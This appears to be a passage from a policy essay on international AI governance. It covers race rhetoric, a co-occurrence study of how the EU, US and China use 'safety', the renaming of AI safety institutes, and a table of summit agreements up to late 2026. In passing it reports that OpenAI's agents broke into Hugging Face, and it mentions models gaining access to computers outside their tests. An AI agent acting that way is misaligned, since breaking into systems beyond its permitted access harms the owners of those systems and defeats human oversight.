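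Khlaaf and Myers West's use of Starr is effective because he worked during a real arms race, against a rival that already had the bomb, which shows that competition with a dangerous enemy doesn't force a country to drop its safety standards. No legislature has set a figure for AI like Starr's for nuclear power. The evidence that race talk causes lower standards is weaker. They show that people who want faster adoption appeal to the race, but those people might have wanted it anyway, for profit or convenience.

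Khlaaf and Myers West are less persuasive when they treat fear of China and fear of losing control of AI as the same excuse. Yoshua Bengio cites loss of control as a reason to license developers, which would slow them down and let governments decide whether they may proceed. Fear of losing control is also less speculative since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. But an executive can combine the two fears by arguing that AI is so dangerous that a responsible American company must build it first. Khlaaf and Myers West are right to be suspicious of that argument, because it uses the danger of AI to justify building it faster.

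### What "safety" means in Brussels, Washington and Beijing

Governments may also fail to cooperate because they use the same words for different things. Guo and Zhang tested this idea on official texts that the EU, the United States and China published between 2023 and 2025, including the EU's AI Act, Joe Biden's executive order on AI and China's Global AI Governance Initiative.

The study recorded which policy terms appeared together within a sliding window of 15 words in each set of texts. It then built three networks, linking terms that appeared together often enough. A term's degree centrality is the share of other terms it is linked to. "High risk" had the highest centrality in the EU network at 0.367, or links to 18 of the 49 other terms. "Risk" ranked first in the American network at 0.388, and *anquan*, a Chinese word that means both safety and security, ranked first in the Chinese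 one at 0.286.

A second measure, eigenvector centrality, scores a term highly if it is linked to other high-scoring terms. Guo and Zhang use it to identify how each government puts its policy into practice. In the EU the top term was "conformity assessment" (0.455), the check a product must pass before sale. In the United States it was "education" (0.437), followed by "employment" and "finance", which fits a country that regulates AI separately in each sector. In China it was a term for AI-generated content (0.484), followed by "labelling".

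The most interesting comparison is which word is most closely associated with "safety" in each set of texts. The association score is 0 when two words appear together as often as chance would predict, and 1 when they always appear together.

| Texts | Closest neighbour of "safety" | Score | What a "safe" system does, on this reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Health | 0.517 | Meets the legal standards for a product that could injure people |
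| United States | Robustness | 0.383 | Keeps working under stress |
| China | Stability | 0.242 | Does not disturb social order |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments are regulating different objects under one name, a condition they call "structural incommensurability". On this view, goodwill would not be enough for an agreement. If all three promised to report serious safety incidents, European officials might report a medical device that misdiagnosed patients, American officials a model that failed under heavy use, and Chinese officials a chatbot that spread banned political material. All three would have kept the promise without learning what they wanted to know.

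There is very little evidence for the American result. "Safety" appears only 26 times in the US texts, against 154 times in the EU's. A single mention of a word falls into 15 successive windows, and "robustness" appears in exactly 15, so the finding probably rests on one mention. The same is true of "reliability", the next closest neighbour.

The European result rests on far more data. Nearly three quarters of the windows that contain "health" also contain "safety", compared with about a fifth expected by chance. But the AI Act often repeats the phrase "health, safety and fundamental rights", so the score may partly reflect standard legal wording. In the Chinese comparison, *anquan* covers both "safety" and "security", so a fair test would have combined those two words in the other two sets of texts. Guo and Zhang also call *anquan* the only term that connects technical matters with political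 aims, but it scores only 0.051 on their measure of how often a term lies between others, against 0.298 for "research and development".

They acknowledge that official texts describe how governments intend to regulate, which may differ from what officials do, and that three governments cannot represent the rest of the world. The texts are also dated, since Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and the collection predates the break-in at Hugging Face and the agreements of autumn 2026.

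Guo and Zhang's conclusion that technical adjustment cannot make cooperation possible goes too far, even if the three meanings differ as much as they think. American, European and Chinese aviation regulators work under very different legal systems but have agreed to accept much of one another's aircraft certification work. They managed this by agreeing on specific tests instead of a general idea of safety. An AI agreement could do the same by covering, for example, any model that gains access to computers outside its test, which officials in all three capitals could recognise without agreeing on why it matters.

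### From "safety" to "security" in the institutes' names

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers said it would concentrate on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. The American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence since October 2026.

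The American government dropped "safety" from its centre's name without putting "security" in its place, although people often describe both changes as a move from safety to security. When Howard Lutnick announced the change, he complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, but he still wanted the centre to make sure that models met national security standards. The international network of institutes has also dropped "safety", and its new name refers to measurement, evaluation and science. That may suit a group that has to keep both Washington and governments with stricter rules as members.

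Britain's institute has continued to study loss of control since its name changed. It still tests how models behave when they act on their own, and in the letter that Andy Burnham read to MPs in November it warned about losing the ability to oversee them. The American change of name had a larger effect because the government changed the institute's job at the same time, telling it to resist foreign regulation. A new name may therefore be a sign of a change in policy, but it is a poor guide to what the change is. Australia founded an AI Safety Institute nine months after Britain dropped "safety" from its institute's name.

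Many languages use one word for both safety and security, including Norwegian (*sikkerhet*), Finnish (*turvallisuus*) and Chinese (*anquan*). Jonas Gahr Støre and Alexander Stubb therefore could not have chosen between the two meanings in their own languages without adding an explanation.

### What governments have signed

If the choice of words decided whether rivals cooperate, the main agreements since 2023 should show it.

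| Agreement | Signatories | US | China | Main promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Build a shared scientific understanding of the risks |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Work together on thresholds for severe risks |
| Paris summit, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations | No | Yes | Make AI inclusive and sustainable |
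| New Delhi, February 2026 | 91 countries and organisations | Yes | Yes | Spread AI's benefits through voluntary projects |
| G7 at Evian, June 2026 | Seven countries and the EU | Yes | Not a member | Discuss the risks and share information |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | 26 countries by 25 September | No | No | Explore an international institution |
| Paris declaration, November 2026 | Nine states and nine companies | No | No | Evaluate models in a common way and share incident reports |

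In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the United States, China and the other signatories wrote that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and called many of the risks "inherently international". They used the word "security" only in "food security" and "cybersecurity", and they named no enemy. This supports the claim that rivals can unite around a common danger, at least when nobody blames either of them for it. But the signatories promised very little. Each country could adapt its policies to its own circumstances, and the firmest commitments were to support research and to meet again.

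Governments tried to be more specific in Seoul six months later. Ten countries and the EU listed the protection of democratic values among their aims in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Ministers from a larger group of countries then agreed to work on thresholds for severe risks, including AI helping people build biological and chemical weapons, according to the British government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

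China is not among the countries listed in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). Talk of democratic values or weapons may not be the reason. Brazil and Ireland, which like China had signed at Bletchley, are missing too, and neither had an obvious reason to object to either subject. A Chinese company, Zhipu (now Z.ai), joined 15 others in Seoul in promising to set thresholds for its own models. The Chinese government evidently did not consider the subject too sensitive for a Chinese developer to discuss with foreigners.

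The thresholds did not follow. The February 2025 Paris summit statement contained none, and in September 2026 the Call's signatories were still asking for an institution that could convene states when a model crossed a threshold.

The Paris summit is a useful test because its French hosts chose much milder language, about inclusion, sustainability and the public interest. China signed the summit's statement, but the United States and Britain refused. JD Vance used the summit to attack excessive regulation. Britain complained that the text was too vague about global governance and did not adequately address national security. More security language might have won over Britain, but it would have done little to address Vance's objection.

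A year later in New Delhi, both Washington and Beijing endorsed a declaration on making AI accessible and useful. Fortune's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) counted 88 endorsing countries and organisations, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later total of 91. The signatories emphasised respect for national sovereignty. They also called for secure and trustworthy AI but made no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). The declaration is the broadest agreement in the table, but it contained almost nothing that either power would have reason to refuse.

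At Evian, the G7 leaders gave frontier AI one paragraph in their *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026). They asked finance ministers and central bankers to discuss the risks, and cyber experts to share more information "as appropriate". They also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). Critics of security language expect this kind of cooperation, in which allies get closer and a government has to earn trust to be let in. Bitter points out that the arrangement leaves out China.

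In September 2026 that summer's warnings about loss of control brought together a different group. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) reported that Støre texted Carney about the plan and had an answer within ten minutes: "Of course. We're in." Carney has proposed a global "technology stability" body to help set norms and limits. According to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026), 26 countries supported the Call by 25 September, six more than at its launch. In November the Paris declaration, as published by the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, listed loss of control among the dangers and stated that no state, company or international organisation could manage all the risks alone. Alarm about a common danger thus helped governments agree quickly, but mostly those that were already on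 good terms and had no leading AI laboratory to restrain.

### Causes other than the choice of words

Seven agreements are too few to isolate the effect of language, and several other things changed between them, most obviously the American government. The United States signed at Bletchley and Seoul under Biden, but under Trump it refused the mild Paris text of 2025, signed an even less demanding one in Delhi and joined neither autumn declaration. The change of president explains more of that record than any change in how summit hosts described AI.

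How much governments have to give up also matters. The only declarations that both Washington and Beijing signed were those at Bletchley and Delhi, where governments promised least. The institution that the Call's signatories want to explore could eventually limit what American or Chinese companies do, but such limits would require little sacrifice from most of the other countries that signed. According to Zeff and colleagues, the leaders behind the Call think Washington is reluctant because AI is driving American share prices and growth. If those leaders are right, a president with the same economic interests might have refused however carefully Støre chose his words. Støre himself saw rivalry in Washington's position, which he summed up as "the only thing that matters is beating China".

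China has its own reasons for its choices. It is promoting an organisation in Shanghai, so it has little incentive to help launch a competing institution on someone else's terms. It also wants relief from chip controls and may prefer to hold back safety commitments to trade for that relief.

A more basic weakness of the table as evidence is that governments offer a rival only texts they think it might sign, so none of these agreements describes AI as a contest with China. Leaders use that language in speeches to their own legislatures and in documents for allies, such as the American agencies' September accusation of copying. Comparing summit texts can show whether governments will sign a statement about a common danger, but not how much damage hostile language does outside the summit. Fu Cong's complaints about technological barriers suggest that it does some damage, but the barriers, especially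 the limits on chips, probably matter more to Beijing than the speeches that justify them.

Rivals sometimes continue technical work together despite hostile speeches. Max draws on research into EU-Russia relations, where trade, energy and education ties continued while security relations got worse. On this account, people who solve practical problems together think about one another in concrete terms, while leaders who rarely meet rely on general ideas about the enemy. Max therefore expects technical cooperation on AI to continue alongside strategic rivalry, but doubts that it will end the rivalry. He also warns that depending on a rival without shared institutions can make a security dilemma worse.

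Security concerns have blocked some cooperation in space but not all of it. American and Russian astronauts kept flying together to the International Space Station after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, because neither country could easily run the station alone. But since 2011 the US Congress has barred NASA from working directly with China without special permission, partly for fear of spying, and China now has its own station. NASA and its Russian partner had an agreement, shared equipment and years of joint work before relations collapsed. American and Chinese AI researchers have no comparable project, so a similar ban could stop official cooperation on AI safety before it had properly begun.
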